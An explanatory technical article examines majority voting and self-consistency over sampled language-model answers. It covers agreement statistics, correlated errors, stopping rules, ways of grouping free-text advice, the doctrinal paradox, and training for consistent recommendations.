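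where the bracket is worth 1 if answer *i* reached conclusion *a* and 0 if it didn't. On school mathematics problems, Google's PaLM-540B scored 56.5% with greedy decoding and 74.4% with the vote. Wang and colleagues suggested that many lines of reasoning lead to the right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong ones.

To count votes, a program must be able to match the answers. It can match numbers or options from a list directly, but free-text advice needs an extra step to decide which answers agree. The calculations below assume that the software can already sort answers such as "repay the loan" and "keep the savings" into separate groups.

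Some developers now use voting mainly for repeatability. *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that assigns billing codes to medical consultations. Its developers added a vote because identical runs gave different predictions. The runs happen at the same time, so the vote adds little delay, but the cost rises in proportion to the number of runs.

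### How often two votes agree

Suppose there are only two possible recommendations and each answer gives the more frequent one with probability *p*. If the number of samples *n* is odd, there can be no tie, and the probability that the vote returns the more frequent recommendation is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly *k* of the *n* answers give that recommendation. The formula assumes the answers are independent, which is reasonable for repeated samples of the same request because each sample uses its own random draws.

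In the loan example, 70% of answers recommend repaying. With five samples, the probability that exactly three recommend it is 0.309, that four do is 0.360 and that all five do is 0.168. These add up to 0.837, so the majority vote is for repaying 84% of the time. The repeat agreement of two separate votes is 0.837² + 0.163² = 0.727. A couple who each take a five-sample vote therefore get the same advice 73% of the time, compared with 58% for single answers.

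The table gives this repeat agreement for other shares and numbers of samples.

| Share of the more frequent recommendation | 1 sample | 5 samples | 21 samples | 101 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 91% | 99.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 58% | 73% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 52% | 57% | 71% | 96% |
| 55% | 51% | 52% | 56% | 74% |

Voting works very well against occasional stray answers. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that models contradicted themselves on legal questions, but many of the splits were like 19 to 1, and a five-sample vote would almost eliminate those conflicts. Voting helps least on closely balanced questions, where single answers vary most. If 55% of single answers favor one side, even a 101-sample vote returns that side only about 84% of the time, and about one couple in four would still get opposite advice when the partners ask separately.

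For two majority votes to agree 95% of the time, each needs about 21 samples if the more common of two answers has a 70% share, about 380 if it has 55%, and about 9,500 if it has 51%. The required number grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the two answers' shares, so halving the gap quadruples the number of samples needed. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) cites theoretical work that finds the same relationship.

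A narrow result deserves less trust than a clear one. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives a formula for the reliability of a vote won by a margin of *d*, which carries over to repeated samples. If the more frequent recommendation has the share *p*, the winner is that recommendation with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^d}$$

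When 70% of the model's answers give the majority view, the winner of a five-sample vote has a 98.6% chance of being that view if the vote is 5–0 and a 92.7% chance if it is 4–1. If the vote is 3–2, the chance is 70%, the same as for a single answer. On the loan question, 44% of five-sample votes end 3–2.

Voting avoids one fault of greedy decoding, which told every tenant in the lease example to sign even though most sampled answers advised against it. A vote over 101 samples advises against signing about 98% of the time. The rewording that reversed the greedy answer would hardly affect the vote, because it moved the share of answers against signing by only three points. But if a new wording moved that share from 52% to 48%, it would nearly always reverse the result of a vote over several thousand samples.

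### Votes that were run again

The binomial formula describes an ideal case, and a few researchers have tested real votes by repeating or extending them. *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) reports five repetitions of a five-sample vote on 181 difficult questions. The open model GPT-OSS 20B scored 26.5% in one repetition and 18.8% in another, so at least 14 answers changed between right and wrong.

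Xiao (2026), in *Route-Verify-Vote*, used larger votes on 1,000 reasoning questions, each with four options of which any number could be correct. Two single runs gave different answers to 214 questions on average. Xiao took a 16-sample vote on every question, then added another 16 samples on the 201 questions with the narrowest margins. The winner changed on 33 of them. Of these 33 changes, 29 were among the 90 questions where the first vote had been tied or won by no more than two votes. The second count included the first 16 answers, so two separate votes would probably have differed more often.

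*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* by Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reports much larger differences. They compared two 50-sample votes by GPT-4.1 mini on each of 178 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. The two votes had different winners on 40% of the questions. Even when at least 98% of the answers in one vote agreed, the other vote had a different winner 17% of the time.

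Random sampling can't plausibly explain that last figure. If 49 of 50 independent answers agree, the model almost certainly gives that answer often enough that it would win another vote of 50. But the paired votes came from different batches of data, collected under different conditions, so something other than the random draw had probably changed how often the model gave each answer.

A majority vote averages out only the differences between its own samples. If the provider replaces the model overnight, all of the next day's samples come from the new model, so the majority answer may change. The same can happen when a service searches once and then samples five answers, because all five rely on the same pages and a later search may return different ones.

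### When the most frequent answer is wrong

The binomial formula is better known as part of Condorcet's jury theorem, where *p* is each voter's probability of being right. If the voters err independently, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict when *p* is above one half and less likely to when *p* is below it.

A language model has a different *p* for every question. Suppose that on a question with two options, it chooses the right one 30% of the time. A majority vote over 21 samples makes the advice much more stable than a single sample does, but the vote is right less than 3% of the time. With more than two options, the right answer can still win with 30% of the votes if each wrong option gets fewer.

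Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, compared majority voting with a single answer on GPQA Diamond, using two small open models and drawing 64 samples per question. Voting lowered the expected accuracy on 57% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 66% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting raised accuracy by a large amount on a minority of questions.

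A stronger model's samples can also agree on a wrong answer. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1's majority answer was wrong in 48% of the GPQA cases where at least 80% of its samples agreed, so a large majority is limited evidence that the advice is right.

Samples from one model are independent on any one question, but across a set of questions they tend to get the same ones wrong, because they share the same leaning on each. For example, *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combined three ways of using one model to classify speakers at city council meetings, with accuracies of 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2%. A majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, compared with the 94.3% expected if their errors had been independent.

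*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how much correlation reduces the value of extra votes. If any two votes have a correlation of γ, then *n* votes are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

independent ones, as measured by how much the vote share varies. With a correlation of 0.2, 101 votes are worth fewer than five, and no number of votes can be worth more than five. This correlation limits accuracy but not stability, because a mistake that all the samples share repeats just as reliably as a correct answer.

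Reasoning at length before answering may make the problem worse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, using the same weights. In all ten comparisons, reasoning raised the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem would match. On one set of mathematics problems, it rose from 30% to 49% for the larger model.

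Wrong answers are more likely to win a vote when they coincide more often. But the reasoning models also made fewer mistakes to begin with. Across the eight models in the study, an eight-sample vote removed about a quarter of the errors on those mathematics problems, whether or not the models reasoned first. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to answers that seemed more confident. This was not significantly better than counting the answers in any of the 280 combinations of method, model and test set.

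### Missing the same page

Long documents are a common source of shared errors. A tenant may paste in a 40-page lease with an unfavorable break clause on page 20. If the model tends to overlook the middle of a long text, most samples will miss the clause and the vote will return the same error.

*Self-Consistency Falls Short!* (Byerly and Khashabi, 2024) compared eight-sample self-consistency with greedy decoding on seven long-document tasks, using eight models, including GPT-4o. In 53 of the 56 combinations of model and task, self-consistency brought no significant improvement, and in some it made the results worse. Only the one multiple-choice task used a counted vote, and no model improved significantly on it. On the other tasks, another model picked the best of the eight answers, so poor selection may explain some of the failures.

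In another experiment, Byerly and Khashabi gave models 10, 20 or 30 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. When asked to identify the document, the models became less accurate as it moved further back. With the right document near the end of 30, none of the eight samples identified it in nearly 60% of cases, so no method of choosing among those samples could have produced the right answer.

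The models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle long texts better. Drawing more samples from the same text repeats the same bias, so a remedy would have to change the input, for instance by giving the model one section of the lease at a time.

### Gains and costs for reasoning models

Recent models make fewer errors on standard tests, so a vote has less to correct. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight models released in 2025 on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, asking each model every question five times. The table compares the first answer with the majority answer for four of the models.

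| Model | First answer right | Vote right | Errors corrected | Right answers lost | All five answers the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3% | 99.0% | 18 | 0 | 92.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.1% | 98.0% | 13 | 4 | 91.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.6% | 98.6% | 14 | 3 | 93.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 58.7% | 62.6% | 98 | 58 | 35.3% |

GPT-5's first answer was wrong on about 28 questions, and a majority vote over five samples corrected 18 of them, so most of these errors were occasional slips. These figures don't support Ku's conclusion that the best models repeat their errors in all five samples, leaving the vote nothing to correct. The overall gain was small because GPT-5 made so few errors.

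Taking five samples uses about five times as many tokens as taking one, even when the model rarely makes errors, and a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens for each sample. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on a mathematics test rose from 98% with one sample to 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15. Going from three samples to 15 added only 0.4 points and used five times as many tokens. Loo's study was small, and a second model chose the final answer instead of a program counting votes.

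Voting over very few samples can fail to help. *Batch-of-Thought* (2026) reports that voting over three samples roughly tripled the cost and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on one test and 2.5 on another, though the paper promotes a competing method. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), however, where models graded other models' texts, the majority of three ratings was more accurate than the average single rating, while switching off sampling lowered accuracy.

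All these tests have an answer key. On a question with no right answer, such as a closely balanced choice between repaying a loan and keeping savings, a vote can't raise accuracy, so the only benefit of the extra samples is a more stable answer.

### When to stop sampling

A service can save money by stopping as soon as the result seems clear. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) sets out a widely used rule from Adaptive-Consistency, a method that Aggarwal and colleagues published in 2023. After each answer, the program takes the vote counts *v*₁ and *v*₂ of the two leading recommendations. It then calculates the probability that the leader would stay ahead if sampling went on forever:

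$$P\left(\theta > \tfrac{1}{2}\right), \qquad \theta \sim \text{Beta}(v_1 + 1,\; v_2 + 1)$$

Here θ is the leader's true share of the votes for those two recommendations. The rule starts with every share from 0 to 100% equally likely, and the Beta distribution describes how likely each share is after the votes so far. The probability that θ is above 50% is 97% after a 4–0 start, 66% at 3–2 and 96% at 14–6. With a threshold of 95%, the program would stop after four matching answers but continue at 3–2.

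Loo reports that Aggarwal and colleagues needed up to 7.9 times fewer samples this way and lost less than 0.1% in accuracy. The reduction comes mostly from easy questions, where single answers would usually have agreed anyway.

On close questions, the rule can stop too soon. If the true split is 55 to 45, the first four answers all match about 13% of the time, and in nearly a third of those cases they match on the less common recommendation. The 95% threshold is correct on average if all shares are equally common, but it doesn't guarantee 95% reliability on a question near an even split.

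Stricter rules limit the error for every question. *CITE* (2026) presents a rule that limits the chance that the program ever misidentifies the model's most likely answer, no matter when it stops, and doesn't need a list of possible answers in advance. Such guarantees require more samples. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) notes that an earlier rule of this kind, PPR-1v1, can be too cautious for practical budgets. *BARS* (2026) lets the program refuse to answer when the winner is uncertain, although its guarantee concerns the model's majority answer, which may not be correct.

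Xiao used a simpler rule, drawing 32 samples at a time until the leading answer was at least 12 votes ahead or the total reached 512. This scored 77.3%, compared with 75.9% when every question got 32 samples. Xiao acknowledges that a 12-vote lead doesn't always mean the same thing. If only two answers received votes, the Beta formula gives the leader a 98% chance of staying ahead at 22–10 but only about 70% at 262–250.

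### Voting and deliberating

One could reply that a vote does roughly what a careful adviser does, such as a doctor who considers a case from several angles before she decides. Wang and colleagues compare their method to the way people feel more confident in an answer when different ways of thinking lead to it. A rare line of reasoning is also less likely to determine the advice in a vote than in a single sample.

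But the samples never interact, which allows them to run in parallel. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this lack of interaction as one of the method's properties. Suppose one of five answers about the lease takes the break clause into account and the other four miss it. That answer loses the vote four to one, although a discussion that raised the clause might have changed the other four recommendations.

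Ku's study provides some evidence that counting votes can discard the best argument. Ku trained a small DeepSeek model to score the quality of its own reasoning, then used the scores to choose among five answers. On 77 questions, this got 63.6% right, compared with 55.8% for a majority vote. On the nine questions where the scores led to the right answer and the vote didn't, only one or two of the five samples were right. The reasoning in those samples covered each option more carefully, while the majority shared similar mistakes. The study tested only one small model choosing among finished answers, so it doesn't show that a discussion would have done as well.

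Taking a majority vote over samples is like asking the same doctor on five different days and following her most common recommendation. This protects the patient from one bad day, but it doesn't make her compare what she noticed on one day with what she overlooked on the others. If the software shows the user an explanation from one of the winning samples, it can't include the reasons for rejecting the other answers' advice, because the model wrote it without seeing those answers.

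## How can a vote be taken over free-text advice?

Two pieces of free-text advice almost never match word for word. A reply about a loan or a lease usually gives reasons, conditions and a warning along with its recommendation, and two replies can agree on some of these and differ on the rest. Somebody has to decide which differences matter before a program can count the votes.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to leave a job she dislikes, and the software samples eight replies. The replies here are invented and much shorter than real ones.

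1. Leave now. The job is making you ill.
2. Leave if you have six months' savings.
3. If you could live on your savings for six months, leave.
4. Leave once you have another offer.
5. Stay until you have another offer, then leave.
6. Stay. You would miss the salary.
7. Stay, and ask your manager for different work.
8. Stay. Most jobs improve after the first year.

All eight replies are worded differently, so counting exact matches puts each one in its own group. Grouping them by their opening words is no better, because it would count reply 5 as advice to stay, although it means much the same as reply 4.

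### Which replies count as the same?

The table groups the eight replies in five ways, from broadest to narrowest. The last column gives the repeat agreement of single answers, assuming each group's share of these eight replies matches its true share of the model's replies.

| What has to match | Size of each group | Winner | Repeat agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to leave at all | 5 leave, 3 stay | Leave | 0.53 |
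| Whether to leave now, on a condition or not at all | 1 now, 4 on a condition, 3 stay | Leave on a condition | 0.41 |
| The particular condition as well | 1 now, 2 savings, 2 offer, 3 stay | Stay | 0.28 |
| The reason as well | 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | Tie between savings and offer | 0.19 |
| The exact words | Eight groups of 1 | None | 0.13 |

Leaving wins five to three under the broadest grouping, although only one of those five replies recommends leaving now. Counting the two conditions separately makes "stay" the winner, even though the replies are the same. If replies must also give the same reason to be grouped together, the three that recommend staying no longer match one another.

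Sorting answers into narrower groups also makes the advice look less stable. According to *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025), if answers spread evenly over many options, the probability that two voters agree falls to roughly one divided by the number of options, plus a little for whatever the voters have in common. A developer could therefore report more stable advice just by using broader groups.

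The user's purpose can help settle whether two replies agree. If the woman wants to know whether to resign on Monday, replies 4 and 6 agree, because neither advises her to resign then. If she wants to know whether to start looking for another job, they disagree. Software that compares free-text replies has to choose which question to compare them on, often in a step that neither the user nor the developer can see.

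### Asking a model to pick

*Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) has the model choose the reply. Software samples several replies, pastes them all into one new request and asks the model which is most consistent with the others. The user gets that reply unchanged. The method needs no program to extract or count answers.

Universal self-consistency did about as well as a counted vote on tasks where answers could be counted. With eight samples from Google's PaLM 2-L, it solved 90.2% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 90.4% for a counted vote and 85.7% for greedy decoding. On open-ended questions designed to invite common misconceptions, where no program could count the answers, it raised the share of answers rated truthful from 62.1% with greedy decoding to 67.7%.

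The instruction to pick the most consistent reply leaves open how to group the eight replies about the job. The model could reasonably pick reply 6, because three replies simply recommend staying, or reply 4, because most replies recommend that she eventually leave. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the question called for a list and no two lists matched, so the model picked the list whose items appeared most often in the others. Here, that approach would favor replies 2 to 5, because each combines "leave" with a condition that another reply shares.

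More samples normally make a vote more reliable, but universal self-consistency did worse on the school problems with 16 replies than with eight. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the model has trouble with long inputs and counts imperfectly. The task may be even harder for smaller models. In *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal, 2026), an eight-billion-parameter Llama model chose among 16 of its own news summaries. Its choices scored 28.2 for word overlap with a reference summary, while random choices scored 29.2.

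Consistency may also be the wrong criterion. Chen and colleagues improved the word-overlap score for summaries of government reports from 40.2 to 42.4 by asking for the most detailed candidate instead of the most consistent one. For advice about a job, the most detailed reply might well be more useful too, but it could recommend something that none of the other replies do.

### Grouping by mutual entailment

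Another approach is to sort the replies into groups first, then have a program do the counting. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar used this approach in their work on semantic entropy, a measure of a model's uncertainty. Two replies belong in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that anyone who accepts one must also accept the other.

In practice, a language model judges whether one reply entails another. The software puts the first reply in a group. It then compares each new reply with one member of every existing group, testing for entailment in both directions, and adds the reply to the first group where both tests succeed. If there is no such group, the reply starts a new one.

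For the job question, replies 1 and 2 stay separate. Advice to leave now, whatever her savings, entails advice to leave if she has six months' savings, but not the reverse. Replies 2 and 3 entail each other, so they form a pair. Replies 4 and 5 are less clear. Most people would take "leave once you have another offer" to mean that she should stay until then, but a strict reader could object that this doesn't follow.

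Replies 6, 7 and 8 fall into three separate groups because each contains something the others lack. If the judge accepts replies 4 and 5 as a pair, the vote is tied, as in the fourth row of the table. If the software first reduces each reply to its recommendation and condition, the same test groups the last three replies together and "stay" wins. For long replies full of reasons and warnings, comparing the complete texts would probably put almost every reply in its own group.

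The order of the replies can also affect the grouping. Suppose a ninth reply is "Stay for now", and the judge marks it as equivalent to both reply 5 and reply 6. If "Stay for now" comes first, both of them join its group. If it comes last, they are already in different groups and it can join only one.

A developer can make the comparison less ambiguous by telling the judge exactly what to compare. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) does this for factual questions. The software generates one answer at temperature 0 and several more at temperature 1. A judge model then decides whether each of the later answers names the same person, place or thing as the first, ignoring everything else. The software returns the first answer if at least half of the others support it, and otherwise gives no answer.

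If the temperature-zero reply about the job were "Leave once you have another offer", a judge that compared only whether she should ever leave would count five of the eight samples as agreeing, and the software would return that reply. A judge that also compared the conditions would count only two, and she would get no advice. "The thing that answers the question" is fairly easy to identify when the question asks for a name, but much harder when it asks what to do.

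### Agreement in embedding space

Ontalvilla and colleagues use embeddings instead of a judge. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each reply becomes a point in a space with many dimensions, and replies that agree lie close together.

The software begins with every reply in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until only one is left. It then has to decide which stage of the merging to use. For each reply, it computes the average distance *a* to the rest of its own group and the average distance *b* to the nearest other group, and scores the reply as

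$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The score is close to 1 when a reply fits well within its group. The software picks the stage with the highest average score, takes the largest group at that stage and returns the reply closest to that group's center.

When Ontalvilla and colleagues used embeddings of the complete replies to choose one of 256 samples per question, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on competition mathematics was 63.9%, compared with 52.8% for a random choice. Embedding only the final answers raised accuracy to 69.2%, and an ordinary majority vote reached 71.9%. They conclude that embeddings of complete replies also reflect the wording and structure of the reasoning, which can separate replies that reach the same answer.

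The same problem could affect advice. An embedding model might put reply 6 ("You would miss the salary") near replies 2 and 3, because all three are about money. Those three would form the largest group, and the reply closest to its center would probably be 2 or 3. The woman would be advised to leave if she had six months' savings, even though one of the three replies in the group was for staying.

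Choosing the stage automatically also means that nobody sets how fine the groups are. The next eight replies may produce a different arrangement of points and a different number of groups, even if the model's leaning hasn't changed.

It isn't clear that replies form separate groups. For Llama, choosing the reply closest to the center of all the points was as accurate as grouping the replies first. Ontalvilla and colleagues take this as a sign that replies may thin out gradually around one center. Their results for a Qwen model suggest otherwise, since grouping got 89.9% of the problems right, compared with 85.3% for the overall center. They tested mathematics, programming and news summaries, but not dialogue.

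### Choosing the reply most like the others

The software can also skip the groups and return the reply with the highest average similarity to the whole set. Statisticians call this minimum Bayes risk selection, because it minimizes the expected loss when the loss measures how much the chosen text differs from another draw. If *u* measures the similarity of two texts and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the samples, the choice is

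$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{h} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u(h, y_i)$$

where *h* runs over the same samples. If *u* is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, the formula picks the most frequent answer. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) therefore treats self-consistency as a special case. Aboulalaâ points out why exact matching is useless for whole texts: it treats a near-paraphrase as just as wrong as an unrelated sentence.

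Applying this to the job question means ordering the recommendations from boldest to most cautious: leave now, leave with savings, leave with an offer, stay. Two replies with the same recommendation have a similarity of 1. In the last column of the table, replies with neighboring recommendations have a similarity of 0.5, and those further apart have a similarity of 0.

| Replies | Average similarity, exact match | Average similarity, half credit for neighbors |
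|---|---|---|
| 1 (leave now) | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 2 and 3 (savings) | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 4 and 5 (offer) | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 6, 7 and 8 (stay) | 0.38 | 0.50 |

"Stay" wins with exact matching, but "leave once you have another offer" wins when neighboring replies get half credit, because it lies between the savings replies and the stay replies and gets credit from both. It wins whenever neighbors get more than a third of a point. The program doesn't explicitly group replies, but the similarity scores have the same effect because they determine which replies count toward each other.

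The middle option can be a poor answer that hardly anybody would choose outright, though it seems reasonable for the job. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) describes a customer whose router keeps losing its connection. The model was instructed to write either a list of repair steps or an email requesting a replacement, but not both. Of six candidates, two were lists, three were emails and one mixed the two. Minimum Bayes risk selected the mixture, the only candidate that broke the instructions.

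To see how often something similar happens, Eikema and colleagues built 3,000 sets of replies, each with 25 replies of every type, such as 25 lists and 25 paragraphs. The selected reply was also the best representative of its own type in 36% of cases with one common similarity measure and 48% with another. They suggest grouping the replies first and then selecting within the largest group. On single questions from the MT-Bench test, this raised the share of answers that a judge model preferred to GPT-4o's from 76.3% to 80.0%, a gain of about three questions, since the test has only 80. Grouping first also brings back the original problem, because which group is largest depends on how finely the replies are divided.

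A language model can supply the similarity scores too. *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2024) uses a judge model to rate 30 candidates against one another. That takes 870 ratings per question if the judge rates every candidate against each of the other 29, which Eikema and colleagues consider too much computation for everyday use.

### Reusing worked examples as a test

Developers often include a few worked examples in a request, known as few-shot examples, to show the model what a good answer looks like. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples*, use them a second time to score the candidates. If *q* is the user's question, *r* a candidate reply of *L* tokens and *X* the set of examples, the score is

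$$S(r) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log P(r_t \mid q, X, r_{<t}) \;-\; \Big[\log P(a_i \mid q_i, \tilde{X}_i) - \log P(a_i \mid q_i)\Big]$$

The first term is high if the reply is a likely continuation of the examples. For the second term, the software finds the example whose question *q*ᵢ is most similar to the user's. It replaces that example with the user's question and the candidate reply, giving the set *X̃*ᵢ, and measures how much this set raises the probability of the example's known answer *a*ᵢ. The software subtracts this rise because a large one can mean that the candidate merely copies the style of the examples.

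Suppose a career adviser wrote the examples and always attached a condition to her advice. The first term might be −0.8 for reply 2 and −0.9 for reply 4, so reply 2 is slightly ahead. If reply 2 closely imitates her phrasing, its second term might be 0.6, and reply 4's might be 0.3. Subtracting the second term from the first gives −1.4 for reply 2 and −1.2 for reply 4, so the software returns reply 4.

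Lee and colleagues chose among five candidate answers on seven reasoning tests. Compared with a random choice, their method raised average accuracy from 68.4% to 71.5% for GPT-4o's answers and from 43.4% to 51.3% for a small Llama model's. Universal self-consistency reached 69.4% on GPT-4o's answers when the small Llama model made the choice. Most of these tests have short answers that can be checked against a key, so the results are weak evidence about advice.

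This method isn't a vote, because a candidate's score doesn't depend on how many other replies agree with it. It can still make advice more stable. If one reply in four recommends waiting for an offer, and such replies always score highest, the woman would get that minority recommendation 90% of the time, because at least one of the eight samples would contain it. Whether that is an improvement depends on how good the adviser's examples are.

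### When the judge changes its mind

All these methods use a model to compare the replies, and its output can vary for the same reasons as the advice. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) raises a similar concern about models that combine citizens' opinions into a joint statement. A model's decision is opaque and probably not reproducible, unlike a voting rule, which is an explicit procedure that anyone can check.

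Variation in the judge can undo the stability that sampling is meant to provide. Suppose a judge model uses the broadest grouping of the job replies half the time and keeps the two conditions apart the other half. Two people with the same eight replies would then get opposite recommendations half the time.

Chen and colleagues tested one source of variation by shuffling the candidates into five random orders. Accuracy on the school mathematics problems hardly changed, averaging 89.7% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. But they report average scores, not how often the model picked the same reply.

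Judges also make plain mistakes. Ontalvilla and colleagues used a small Qwen model to check mathematical answers against a key, and its verdicts matched human labels in 95.5% of 200 cases. Eight replies form 28 pairs, so a judge with that accuracy would misjudge at least one pair 72% of the time if its errors were independent. Many of these errors wouldn't affect the winner, but deciding whether two pieces of advice agree is presumably harder than deciding whether two formulas do.

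An open judge model run with greedy decoding on a batch-invariant server would return the same verdict for the same replies in the same order. Embedding models don't sample, so their results are already repeatable apart from rounding. This repeatability doesn't help if the next eight replies fall near a boundary between groups.

### Voting on the parts

Since a reply contains several parts, the software could vote on each part separately and build an answer from the winners. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026) do this for questions with several correct answers in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*. They turn each of 20 samples into a set of items and keep every item that appears in at least half of the samples. On average, the resulting set differs from the samples by as few items as possible, though it may not match any of them exactly.

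When Tomov and colleagues tested their method with a small Gemma model, answers had an average of 0.73 wrong or missing items, compared with 0.89 for self-consistency. The method returns an empty answer if the samples have nothing in common, such as when three replies name the Pacific, the Atlantic and the Indian Ocean as the ocean bordering the United States. The researchers regard this as a useful way to abstain.

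This works well for a list of documents to take to a lawyer, because each item is useful by itself, but it works badly for the job question. "Leave" appears in five of the eight replies, so it stays. The savings condition and the offer condition appear in two replies each, so both are dropped. The assembled advice is "Leave", although four of the five replies containing that word attached a condition to it.

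The parts of an argument depend on one another even more closely. Suppose a customer asks whether to sue a supplier, and she should sue if and only if there was a valid contract and the supplier broke it. The software samples three replies.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sample 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Sample 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

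Each sample is logically consistent, but the majority line isn't. Its answers are that the customer had a valid contract, that the supplier broke it and that she shouldn't sue, a combination no sample gave.

*The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) presents the same table for a court of three judges. It traces the problem to Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager's 1986 work on how courts reach decisions, and credits Christian List and Philip Pettit with the first mathematical treatment, in 2002. List and Pettit's work started the field of judgment aggregation, which studies how groups can combine yes-or-no judgments on connected questions. Kornhauser named the problem the "doctrinal paradox" in 1992, according to *The doctrinal paradox* (2018). It is also called the discursive dilemma.

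*Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) explains List and Pettit's argument as a dilemma between two ways of using the majority. If the court votes on the premises and derives the conclusion from them, the supplier is liable. If each judge reaches a conclusion alone and the court counts only those conclusions, the supplier isn't liable. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) quotes Kornhauser and Sager as writing, "We have no clear understanding of how a court should proceed".

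When suing requires two premises to hold, everyone who votes to sue also accepts both, so a majority for suing guarantees a majority for each premise. Voting on the premises instead of directly on whether to sue can therefore add recommendations to sue but never remove any.

More samples can make the conflict more likely. Suppose each reply accepts each premise with probability 0.65, independently of the other, and so recommends suing with probability 0.65², or about 0.42. Three samples produce the conflict about 13% of the time, but 101 samples produce it about 94% of the time, because the majority then usually accepts each premise but rejects suing. The same happens whenever the probability of accepting each premise is between 0.5 and about 0.71. If suing required five independent premises instead of two, the upper limit would rise to about 0.87.

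Real replies may not behave this way, and the conflict becomes rarer if a model tends to accept or reject both premises together. Even for human groups, *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) describes it as unclear whether the paradox is a significant concern in practice.

### Voting on the conclusion

The software can avoid the inconsistent answer by counting only the conclusions and then showing one complete reply from the winning group. A single run of the model wrote that reply, so its reasons at least belong with its recommendation. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) accepts that a conclusion-based procedure may be enough in law but rejects it as a general solution, because it leaves a group without a common view on the premises.

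With advice, a vote that doesn't settle the premises also leaves the explanation unsettled. "Don't sue" wins by two to one, so the customer sees either sample 2, which denies that there was a contract, or sample 3, which denies that there was a breach. Either way, the other two samples rejected the reason she is given. If she asks again, she may get the same recommendation for a different reason.

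Counting conclusions is easiest if the developer lists the possible conclusions in advance and tells the model to end each reply with one of them. A program can then count them without a judge. The developer still decides how finely to divide the conclusions, but does so openly and before any replies arrive. However, the model can end with a conclusion that doesn't match the rest of its reply.

Conditional replies don't fit such a list until someone knows whether the conditions hold. The software could ask the woman whether she has six months' savings and another job offer, then apply her answers to the eight replies. In the table, "leave if you have savings" is also taken to mean "don't leave if you haven't".

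| What she has | Replies for leaving now | Replies against leaving now |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 7 |
| Savings only | 3 | 5 |
| An offer only | 3 | 5 |
| Both | 5 | 3 |

If she has neither the savings nor the offer, the advice not to leave yet wins by a wide margin, and it no longer matters whether the two conditions belong in the same group. If her circumstances change and she has both, the advice changes too, because the same eight replies then favor leaving by five to three.

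## Can a model be trained to give the same advice each time?

A service that takes a vote has to generate several answers every time someone asks a question. It could instead generate the extra answers during training and adjust the model's weights until two answers to the same question are likely to match. Developers usually do this with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers, a program scores each one, and the training software changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. To make the advice consistent, the score has to depend on how well the answers agree with each other.

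### Rewarding answers that carry the same information

In *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) tried to train a model to give equally informative answers to questions about jobs and investments when only an irrelevant detail changed. They used gender as their test case. For example, two prompts ask which colleges to choose for a master's degree in AI, but one adds "I am a boy" and the other "I am a girl".

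Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer with the others in its group. Here, a group contains both versions of a question and three answers to each. If answer *k* gets the reward *R*ₖ, its advantage is

$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. A limit on each update and a penalty for moving away from a reference model keep the changes gradual.

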